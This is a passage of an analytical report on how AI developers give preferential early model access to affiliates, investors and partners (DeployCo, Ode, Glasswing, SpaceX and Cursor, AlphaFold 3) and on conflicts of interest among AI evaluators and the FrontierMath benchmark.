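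Secret criteria make favouritism hard to detect or rule out. A company left off the list cannot tell whether its security was too weak, whether officials ever considered it, or whether a better-connected competitor asked officials to exclude it.

### OpenAI's Deployment Company

Investors can also get early access in return for their investment. Microsoft has had such a right for years. Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft took a 27% stake and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The existence of this agreement is public, and Microsoft can benefit from it without anyone breaking a rule.

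In March 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was making a similar offer to private equity firms, which buy companies, try to make them more profitable and resell them. OpenAI wanted these firms to join ventures that would install its products in the hundreds of companies they own. In exchange it offered a minimum annual return of 17.5% and early access to new models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lures private equity firms with guaranteed returns in race against Anthropic*, which relayed the report. Private Equity Wire, also citing Reuters, added that the investors would get some protection against losses.

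OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, on May 11, 2026, with more than $4 billion from 19 investors. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, which also includes Goldman Sachs and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. DeployCo sends engineers into other businesses to build AI systems for them. At its launch, it bought a firm of about 150 engineers and specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported in July that a second purchase would bring the total to hundreds of engineers.

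OpenAI holds a majority of DeployCo and controls it, so DeployCo is an affiliate. DeployCo's investors are commercial partners, and some are also customers. The Spanish bank BBVA, for instance, owns shares in DeployCo, buys OpenAI's products and works with OpenAI to develop new ones.

#### Did the investors get early access?

It is unclear from public sources whether the final contracts kept the offer of early access to models. OpenAI (2026) did not mention the offer when it announced DeployCo. This is only weak evidence that the offer was dropped, because OpenAI did not mention the guaranteed return either, and Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that the 17.5% guarantee had survived, along with a cap on the investors' profits. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) described the guarantee and OpenAI's special voting shares,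 but not early access. The Decoder noted that Reuters could not independently confirm either of those terms.

One investor, Bain & Company (2026), said that its private equity clients and the companies they own would have "priority access" to its joint work with DeployCo. This priority applies to engineers' time, not to unreleased models.

OpenAI was more open about what DeployCo's customers would learn. It called DeployCo a standalone business unit but also "an extension of OpenAI", with close links to OpenAI's research and product teams. DeployCo's engineers would build for where OpenAI's models were heading, so that customers could "stay ahead of competitors by building around the capabilities that are coming next". A customer could gain from this even if it never used an unreleased model. In the running example, Brook would know to stop work on its invoice scanner.

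OpenAI is also temporarily lending some of its customer engineers to DeployCo, according to Zhao Ying (2026) of Wallstreetcn, who summarised a Wall Street Journal report. DeployCo's chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's team of such engineers for four years. DeployCo plans to give priority to long-standing OpenAI customers when it chooses its first clients.

Zhao's account of BBVA suggests how much an engineer's knowledge can help a customer. The bank had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed its staff a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. The figures come from a satisfied customer that is also a shareholder, and the story doesn't involve an unreleased model. But an engineer who knew what the next model could do would presumably give even better advice.

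A bank would treat lending staff like this as a wall crossing and record what each person knew. OpenAI could do the same, and could withhold launch dates and test results from its seconded engineers. But that would remove much of what OpenAI is selling, since it advertises DeployCo's closeness to its research as a major advantage.

### Anthropic's venture

Anthropic announced a similar business with Goldman Sachs and the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman a week before OpenAI announced its own. The business launched in July as Ode. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describe it as a standalone company whose core team combines engineers from Anthropic with the staff of Fractional AI, which the venture bought in May.

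| | DeployCo | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI holds a majority and has control | Anthropic is one of several founding partners |
| Capital | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Engineers | Hundreds | About 100 |
| Staff from the developer | Some engineers on temporary loan | Engineers in the core team |
| Models | OpenAI's | Anthropic's first, competitors' where needed |
| Early models for investors | Reportedly offered in March 2026; final terms unknown | No reported offer |

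The founders have not said who, if anyone, controls Ode, so it may not count as Anthropic's affiliate. Ode is less tied to one developer's products than DeployCo is. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* reports that Ode will use competitors' models where Anthropic's do not suit the job. But when Fractional AI was sold, it ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI.

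The two ventures look much alike in the respect that matters most for a head start. According to the founders' joint press release (Goldman Sachs, 2026), Anthropic's models change monthly or even weekly. Ode's engineers will work closely with Anthropic's research and product teams so that the systems they build are ready for those changes from the first day. The first customers will include companies that the investors own.

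Other consultancies could lose business as a result. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) observed that the venture puts Anthropic in direct competition with the largest consulting firms. Some of these firms also sell Anthropic's models to their own clients. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), Ode will join the same partner network as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Like Crane, these firms depend on a supplier that has a stake in their competitor. A few weeks' notice of a new model may be worth more to Ode if it persuades customers to pay for results rather than hours. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that Ode was trying to do this in November.

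Goldman Sachs is the only investor in both ventures. If its staff learn about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, they could pass one developer's secrets to the other. An ordinary information barrier suits this problem well, because neither developer wants its secrets to reach the other, and a large bank already has a control room and staff who know how to run such a barrier.

### What a head start is worth

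A rough estimate is possible from the pace at which models improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a favoured company's model is *t* months ahead on this trend, its time horizon is longer by a factor of

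2^(*t* / 3.6)

For a two-month lead, the factor is 2^(2 / 3.6), or about 1.5. The table applies the same formula to other leads, assuming everyone else's model has a 20-hour time horizon.

| Lead | Factor | Favoured company's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (roughly the GPT-5.6 Sol preview) | 1.1 | 22 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 24 hours |
| 2 months (roughly Glasswing, at least) | 1.5 | 29 hours |
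| 3 months | 1.8 | 36 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 63 hours |

If the trend is steady, a given lead always multiplies the hours a model can manage by the same factor, so the gap in hours grows as models improve. A two-month lead adds about 9 hours when the public model manages 20. A year later, the public model would manage about 200 hours and the same lead would add about 95.

The calculation assumes smooth progress, but developers release models in steps, so a company with a two-month lead might have a model barely better than the public one, or one far ahead of the trend. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead, a two-month lead would mean a time horizon only 1.2 times as long.

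Profit also doesn't rise in proportion to the time horizon. If Brook's product needs a model that can do an hour's bookkeeping, the public model is already good enough and the lead is worth little. If the product needs a model that can do 25-hour tasks, Brook may be unable to sell it without the lead. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so progress in bookkeeping may be slower or faster. Customers also usually need a success rate well above 50%.

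The estimate also assumes that competitors have nothing better than the same developer's public model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. A company without access to an OpenAI preview could switch to a model like that, which would reduce its disadvantage. But the formula leaves out the extra time a favoured company gets to redesign its product, train its staff and sign up customers.

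Glasswing mainly gave partners time to repair their software before attackers got a similar model, so time horizons are the wrong measure of what they gained. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have such a model within 6 to 12 months.

### The antitrust case against Glasswing

Soon after the launch, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that Glasswing might break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade, including some agreements to share information. Glasswing's partners include many of the world's most powerful companies, and they exchange technical findings that outsiders do not see. Singh worried that these exchanges could lead the partners to behave alike in ways that harm everyone else.

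Singh also argues that the partners could be taking part in a collective refusal to deal, which courts can sometimes treat as illegal without proof of harm. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike could use the model while smaller security firms could not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also missing from the partners, and Singh found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies were important enough to include.

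The argument for limited release starts from the same facts. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in a line of widely used video code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Releasing the model to everyone would have given attackers this ability on the same day as defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent this.

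Singh accepted that advanced models pose real security risks, but cautioned that AI companies have raised false alarms before. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it expected did not occur. Singh also noted that some critics saw the warnings about Mythos as marketing. That view is hard to defend given the 10,000 serious flaws that partners had found by June, even though Anthropic itself reported the number. Still, security arguments do not justify every restriction. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed Amazon's analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those that publicly available models already posed.

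The refusal-to-deal charge seems weaker than the information-sharing charge. Section 1 concerns agreements, and a company acting alone can generally choose its customers. Anthropic appears to have picked the partners itself. The charge would be much stronger if Google or CrowdStrike had helped decide which competitors to exclude, but Singh gives no evidence that they did.

Singh's concern about competition does not depend on that legal point. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack would affect is a sensible way to reduce harm, but it favours companies that are already large. A new browser with a million users would be too small to pass, and would reach the market with more undiscovered flaws than Google's. The expansion in June and the open applications in October reduced this problem, but latecomers had still missed months of access.

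Singh did not want to ban the project. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a planned collaboration. The department could examine how long the exclusive access would last, what partners could share, and how Anthropic would stop them from using the model to improve their commercial products. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid pandemic. A letter makes later enforcement less likely but does not rule it out.

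### Remedies for preferential allocation

An information barrier would not have changed who got these models. If OpenAI signed a contract giving DeployCo's investors each new model six weeks early, the control room would record the transfer as authorised, even if the barrier worked perfectly. A barrier could also leave competitors worse off, because the confidentiality that prevents leaks also keeps them from learning that the contract exists.

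#### Published criteria

Publishing the rules for early access would let companies apply, prepare and complain. It would have helped most with the White House list, where outsiders knew neither the rules nor the members. Critics can already argue about whether Anthropic's test is fair, because Anthropic has published it.

Published criteria can still favour particular companies. Requiring 100 million users or an expensive security certificate would exclude most small firms, even though neither rule mentions financial ties. Developers could reduce this risk by also publishing who received access, when they received it and what financial ties they have to the developer. Some names may need to stay secret for a while because attackers could target a company known to have a powerful hacking tool, but that would not justify secrecy after the model's general release.

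#### Purpose limits

Partners who may use a model only for security can still gain a commercial head start, because work that protects software can also improve it. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking skill comes from its skill at programming. Glasswing partners have used it to write fixes and check new code before release, and Anthropic suggests it could also rebuild old programs in safer languages. Each of these uses makes a product better as well as safer. CrowdStrike sells security products, so even a security-only rule lets it use the model in its core business.

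Purpose limits work better against clearly separate uses, such as running a partner's customer service on the model. An information barrier can help here if it is inside the company that receives the model. Google could give access to its security staff and keep its advertising and Gemini teams out, but keeping out the browser team would be much harder because that team has to install the repairs. A purpose limit also can't stop security staff from noticing how well the model writes code and telling colleagues to plan for it.

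#### Equal release dates

The most direct remedy is to give competitors the model on the same day. If this rule covered all uses, it would end Glasswing, because defenders could no longer start before attackers. A narrower rule would let developers give early access for security but require the same date for all commercial use. DeployCo would then get a new OpenAI model at the same time as other consultancies, and Ode would get Anthropic's at the same time as Accenture. This narrower rule resembles the equal-treatment duties that regulators have imposed on suppliers in other industries, and it would do little harm to security, because installing AI in a mid-sized company is rarely urgent.

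Without early customers, developers would lose help finding faults and showing what a model can do. But they could still run small commercial trials if they chose participants by open application or lottery and either excluded their affiliates and investors or admitted them on the same terms as everyone else.

Giving every company the model on the same date would not give them all the same information about it. The rule would also have to cover briefings, so that Anthropic told Accenture, Deloitte and PwC about coming models whenever it told Ode. The partner network they share would make that easy to arrange. Engineers on loan are harder to cover with a rule, because they bring what they know to every meeting.

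The quality of access can also differ after the release date. OpenAI planned to offer a much faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, producing up to 750 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Only some customers would get it at first, because OpenAI lacked capacity. A developer could release a model to everyone on the same day but give its affiliate the faster version first, leaving the affiliate's competitors with a slower product.

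## Early access within a corporate group

An outside company that wants early access to a model has to offer the developer something in return, such as money, data or new customers, whereas a sibling company may only have to ask the owner it shares with the developer. The sibling and the developer may also share executives, staff and computers, so a barrier between them would interrupt the group's ordinary work.

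The shared owner also judges the costs differently from an independent developer. Suppose early access to Halden's next model would earn Brook an extra $10 million, but would cost Halden $4 million because Crane and other customers would lose trust and buy elsewhere. If Halden were independent, it would refuse unless Brook paid at least $4 million. A parent that wholly owns both companies would gain $6 million whether Brook pays or not.

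An owner with different stakes in the two companies can also gain by moving value from one to the other. If someone owns 40% of Halden and 15% of Brook, moving $100 million of value from Brook to Halden makes that person $25 million richer ($40 million minus $15 million). Such an owner might have Brook overpay for Halden's models or give Halden its data for free, which would benefit Halden at its sibling's expense.

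Affiliates have little reason to sue each other, and Crane normally has no right to an unreleased model even if it finds out that Brook is using one. The remaining potential plaintiffs are minority shareholders, who lose money if the owner moves value out of their company.

### SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

Elon Musk's companies have most of these ties. In February 2026, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models and already owned the social network X. In August, SpaceX also bought Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. The carmaker Tesla is a separate public company. Musk is its chief executive but owns only a minority of its shares, so Tesla is less closely tied to Grok's developer than Brook is to Halden.

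SpaceX had to disclose many of its dealings with Tesla when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. According to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, mainly batteries for its data centres. Tesla owns less than 1% of SpaceX, a stake it received in exchange for its $2 billion investment in xAI. The two companies are also developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do office work and write software. In May 2026 they had not agreed on its financial terms, who would own the resulting intellectual property or how long they would work together.

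The companies' leadership also overlaps. Musk runs both companies and held 85% of SpaceX's votes before the share sale. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's charter lets him take part in competing businesses. *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX's IPO Filing* notes that Ira Ehrenpreis, a longtime Tesla director, joined SpaceX's board in February. Another SpaceX director, Antonio Gracias, used to be Tesla's lead independent director, according to Business Reporter. A bank would treat all three men as above-the-wall staff.

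Tesla began putting Grok in its cars as a voice assistant in 2025, so it uses at least the released models. The disclosures about purchases and directors do not show whether Tesla's engineers get unreleased versions, or whether any rule limits what Musk may tell them about the next version. A listed company has to disclose large transactions with related companies, but free access for an engineer may never be recorded as a transaction.

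In 2024 several Tesla shareholders sued Musk in Delaware over a similar issue, alleging that he had diverted staff and AI chips from Tesla to xAI. Musk owned a larger share of xAI than of Tesla, so the alleged transfer would fit the motive in the second example above.

A suit like this would be harder to bring now. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* (Ervine, 2026) reports that SpaceX bars shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they hold at least 3% of its shares. That stake would be worth $45 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation investors expected before the sale. Tesla, now incorporated in Texas like SpaceX, adopted the same threshold in 2025. SpaceX's bylaws also require arbitration for many other claims and forbid class actions.

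SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, one of Grok's competitors. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use SpaceX's Colossus data centres. The technicians who run those machines could notice a sudden rise in Anthropic's usage and guess that a new model was coming. Encryption can hide Anthropic's data from them but not how busy the machines are. SpaceX would need a barrier between these technicians and the Grok team, even if neither had any contact with Tesla.

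### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

Cursor lets programmers choose among several developers' models to write and correct code. Since the purchase, SpaceX has owned both Cursor and Grok, one of the models Cursor offers. Amazon similarly sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers.

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years. Their contract included a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel if the other comes under new ownership. Suppliers use such clauses in case a company they don't trust buys their customer. OpenAI could cancel only within a limited time after the change.

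The clause took effect months after SpaceX and Cursor began working together. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) quotes SpaceX as saying the companies were already "working closely together" on AI for coding. The two companies built Grok 4.5, which came out in July, while Cursor was still independent and selling OpenAI's models. SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). A clause that also covered joint development with a competitor would have let OpenAI act up to four months earlier.

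On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12, giving the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it had but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it doubted SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It added that Astra's greater abilities gave OpenAI more responsibility for how customers used the model.

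Musk's admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A developer can copy some of a model's abilities this way without obtaining its weights. Song Tae-seop (2026) of the Korean news site Wikitree, citing Gizmodo, notes that distillation is legal and common, although leading developers often forbid it in their terms.

The market research firm IDC thought OpenAI had grounds for concern. Cursor produces many answers from OpenAI's models about writing, reviewing and fixing code, which would be valuable training data for Grok. But IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) also notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing the models.

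IDC argued that the withdrawal "turns model access into a competitive instrument". OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, which would gain if programmers could no longer easily use OpenAI's best models in Cursor. The wish to promote Codex and the fear of copying are hard to tell apart, because both would lead OpenAI to withhold its newest model first. That model is the most useful to copy and the most likely to win customers for Codex.

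Under the planned cutoff, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. IDC expected this to help OpenAI trace misuse, because OpenAI would have a contract with each customer. The change would have reduced the risk of copying but not removed it, because the models' answers would still have appeared inside software that SpaceX owned. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of the tool's user traffic.

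#### What happened after the deadline

OpenAI extended its November 12 deadline for cutting off Cursor, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that programmers can now use the whole GPT-6 family there, including Astra. The agreement strengthens the protections around how SpaceX and its customers may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), relaying Reuters.

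OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies but did not say what it was. Song connects the deal to defences against distillation that OpenAI had described on November 20. OpenAI hides the reasoning its models produce before answering because a competitor could learn a lot from it. The latest models tie this reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and OpenAI has stopped older models with weaker safeguards from reading it. In OpenAI's tests with six attacking models, the average success rate for extracting the reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

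These defences would make the deal less risky for OpenAI, but would not protect the finished code. Programmers have to see the code to use it, and SpaceX could still train Grok on it.

Musk controlled SpaceX as firmly in December as in August, so a change of owner cannot explain why OpenAI changed its mind. The new protections may have reduced the risk enough, or the threat of a cutoff may have won OpenAI better terms. The second explanation would support the view that OpenAI used supply as a weapon, though to bargain with Cursor rather than to exclude it permanently. Cursor was still at a disadvantage, because OpenAI released Astra in September and Cursor did not get it under the old contract. The delay was about as long as the head start that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners.

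### Anthropic, Cursor and Windsurf

Anthropic also competes with SpaceX, but it kept supplying Cursor. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to provide more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor, according to Euronext.

A year earlier, Anthropic had treated another coding tool very differently. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition, an independent maker of coding agents, bought Windsurf in July. Windsurf then regained its access to Claude.

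| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| New or expected owner | OpenAI | SpaceX |
| When the supplier acted | After reports of a planned purchase | Two weeks after the purchase closed |
| Notice | Less than five days, according to Windsurf | 76 days |
| Stated reason | Reluctance to supply a competitor; limited computing power | Doubt that SpaceX would respect the terms |
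| How it ended | Access returned under a different owner | Access continued under the same owner, with new protections |

IDC suggests that Anthropic stayed with Cursor partly because it needs SpaceX's computers. This is plausible because Anthropic pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year and would struggle to replace that much computing power quickly. But Anthropic also had a simpler reason to stay, since some of Cursor's users would probably switch to Claude if OpenAI left. Whatever Anthropic's motive, both companies' decisions depended on who owned Cursor and how they got on with that owner, rather than on evidence that Cursor had misused a model.

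### Could a barrier have reassured OpenAI?

OpenAI said it was concerned that answers sold to Cursor's customers would reach the people training Grok. Information barriers are meant to prevent this kind of leak. SpaceX could have stored OpenAI's answers separately and kept Grok's developers from opening them. A compliance office could have checked each set of data before it passed from Cursor to the Grok team.

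The barrier would have been awkward to run because Cursor and the Grok team were building models together. A single programming session can also mix output from different companies' models. A programmer might ask an OpenAI model to write a function, correct it by hand and then ask Grok to extend it. Grok then receives OpenAI's work through ordinary use, without anyone at SpaceX opening a restricted file. To keep OpenAI's answers out of Grok's training data, SpaceX would have had to exclude every such session, losing some of the most useful examples of how programmers work.

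SpaceX would also have needed to prove that the barrier worked, since OpenAI did not trust its promises. An outside examiner could have traced Grok's training data to its sources and checked who had opened Cursor's stored conversations. OpenAI could have run its own test by having its models write code with rare but harmless patterns for a few test accounts in Cursor. If Grok later reproduced the patterns, OpenAI would have had strong evidence of copying. The absence of the patterns would have been weaker evidence that the barrier worked, because SpaceX could have filtered or rewritten the code before training.

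Even good evidence about the past would not have stopped Musk from removing the barrier a month later, so OpenAI would also have wanted continuing inspections and the right to stop supply quickly if SpaceX failed one. With those terms, a barrier could probably have answered OpenAI's stated concern, but it could not have satisfied OpenAI if the real aim was to help Codex. An offer of an inspected barrier would still have helped reveal OpenAI's motive, because OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse without giving a commercial reason.

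### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

In an earlier example at Alphabet, a sister company had better access without any leak. Isomorphic Labs designs drugs, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is also chief executive of Google DeepMind. In May 2024 the two companies published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including possible drugs.

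Isomorphic could use the full model to develop drugs, while outside scientists got a free website for non-commercial research. The website limited daily predictions and offered only a short list of small molecules, so scientists could not use it to test most potential drugs. DeepMind's preference for Isomorphic was deliberate and public. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue its business.

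More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had published the paper without the code needed to check it. In November 2024, after academics had waited six months, DeepMind released the code and let them apply for the weights. It still barred commercial use and gave Isomorphic's competitors no date for access. That same month, however, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone, including those competitors, could use commercially.

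Isomorphic had a better claim to early use than Brook would, because it had helped build the model. Northrop's missile business has a similar claim when it pays for an improved motor. A barrier between DeepMind and Isomorphic would have prevented this joint work without changing the terms DeepMind offered everyone else.

The difference in access has since grown. Outsiders could use a restricted version of AlphaFold 3, but they have no access to Isomorphic's newer drug design system. Isomorphic announced in February 2026 that the system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting how molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. It published the results but not the model, and revealed little about how the system works.

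### Ending access, delaying it or walling it off

A developer whose customer now belongs to a competitor has three main options, which differ in what they prevent and whom they burden.

| Response | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End access | New answers reaching the competitor through the contract | Answers already stored, and use through customers' own accounts | Customers lose a model, and the supplier's own product may gain |
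| Delay access | Copying of the newest model while it is most valuable | Copying once access begins | The customer falls behind for as long as the delay lasts |
| Wall off access | Answers passing from the customer to its sibling | Hidden breaches, and executives who control both sides | Inspections and slower joint work |

Ending access is the easiest to check, because OpenAI would know at once if it were still serving Cursor under the contract. It is also the harshest response, since customers who have done nothing wrong lose access because of something their supplier's new owner might do. Delay is milder but easier to abuse. A supplier can present a delay as caution while its own product wins customers, so a delay needs an end date or a condition that the customer can meet. An information barrier does the least harm to competition but requires the most trust or inspection.

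A change-of-control clause could combine the three. After a purchase, the supplier would keep selling its released models but withhold new ones until the buyer had built a barrier that an outside examiner accepted. If the buyer failed to do so within, say, six months, the supplier could end the contract. The examiner would have to be independent of both companies, because otherwise the supplier could set a standard that no buyer could meet. Such a clause would have given Cursor a way to earn access to Astra, and given OpenAI more protection in the months before a cutoff than its own clause did.

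None of these options helps a company like Crane when the model belongs to the sibling's own group. SpaceX can tune the next Grok for its coding tool months before makers of independent tools get access, just as OpenAI can with Codex and Anthropic with Claude Code. SpaceX could stop this only by keeping the Grok team and the coding team apart. It is unlikely to do that unless a regulator or an important supplier insists, because it agreed to pay $60 billion largely so that the two teams could work together.

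## Evaluators with ties to developers or their partners

Independent evaluators are supposed to have no stake in what they find, but many rely on the developer for access or income, have friends who work there, or sell services to its competitors.

Ties to a developer or its partners can bias an evaluator's findings, for example by making it reluctant to criticise a company that pays it. They can also lead to confidential information reaching someone who should not have it. An information barrier can help prevent such leaks, but it does little about bias, because an evaluator can be biased even if it only has information it is allowed to have.

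### Dependence for access and income

An evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, and the developer usually decides whether to invite it back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) draws on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on the industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even if nobody censors them. This pressure also affects evaluators that take no money from developers. METR has long declined payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their models and data for much of its work.

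The consulting company Accenture also has a financial tie to Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator, which means it will work inside Anthropic. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture bought in January, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such testing. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that pooled or government money, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

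### Shares, friends and future jobs

An evaluator's staff can have personal reasons to please a developer. For example, a tester who owns shares in Halden, the hypothetical developer, would lose money if a critical report delayed the launch of its next model. A tester who hopes to work at Halden might avoid annoying the people who hire there.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out the most obvious of these conflicts by saying that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture's work is hard to reconcile with the condition on dependence.

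Friendships between evaluators and developers' staff are harder to rule out. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also used to work at OpenAI.

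A developer may want to buy its evaluator. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose for embedded assessments in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer they might one day sell to, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

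These cases show that testers had motives for bias, but not that their findings were biased. A tester who softened a report in the hope of a job would leave little evidence, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that this is rare.

### Evaluators with other customers

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, and it competes with Ode, the consulting business that Anthropic helped to found. It sells Anthropic's models to its own clients, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its sales.

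The work could also give Accenture a head start. Faculty's testers may learn what the next Claude model can do and roughly when it will launch. If they told Accenture's consultants, the consultants could plan client projects around the model while Deloitte and PwC waited for the announcement. Banks use information barriers to stop this kind of leak, and Accenture would need a similar barrier between its testers and its consultants.

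Anthropic presents the connection as an advantage because Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will inform the tests. A barrier could preserve most of this benefit by letting information pass from the consultants to the testers but not back. The testers would still have to be careful with their questions. If they suddenly asked how clients process scanned invoices, the consultants could guess what the next model does well.

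Specialist evaluators may work for several competing developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Working with several developers lets METR compare them and depend less on any one, but it also increases the risk that METR will carry know-how between them.

### FrontierMath and the developer that owned the test

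Information can also flow from the evaluator to the developer. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept most of the problems private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. In December OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

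The dispute began in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to OpenAI's role. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the o3 announcement, and acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch then said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions. Epoch was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

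OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it trained on them. But a developer can benefit from a test without breaking such a promise. It can compare several versions of a model on the test and release the one that scores best. It can also see which areas of mathematics the problems cover and collect other training material in those areas. Either method could raise the model's score more than its general ability in mathematics.

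In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI's earlier result was improper. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that the two tests used different sets of problems. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI tested in December.

A holdout set offers a better check, because a model that has benefited from access should do worse on problems its developer has not seen solved. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both the 250 problems with solutions available to the developer and the 50 without. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

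√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. By the usual statistical standard, the gap would have to exceed about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

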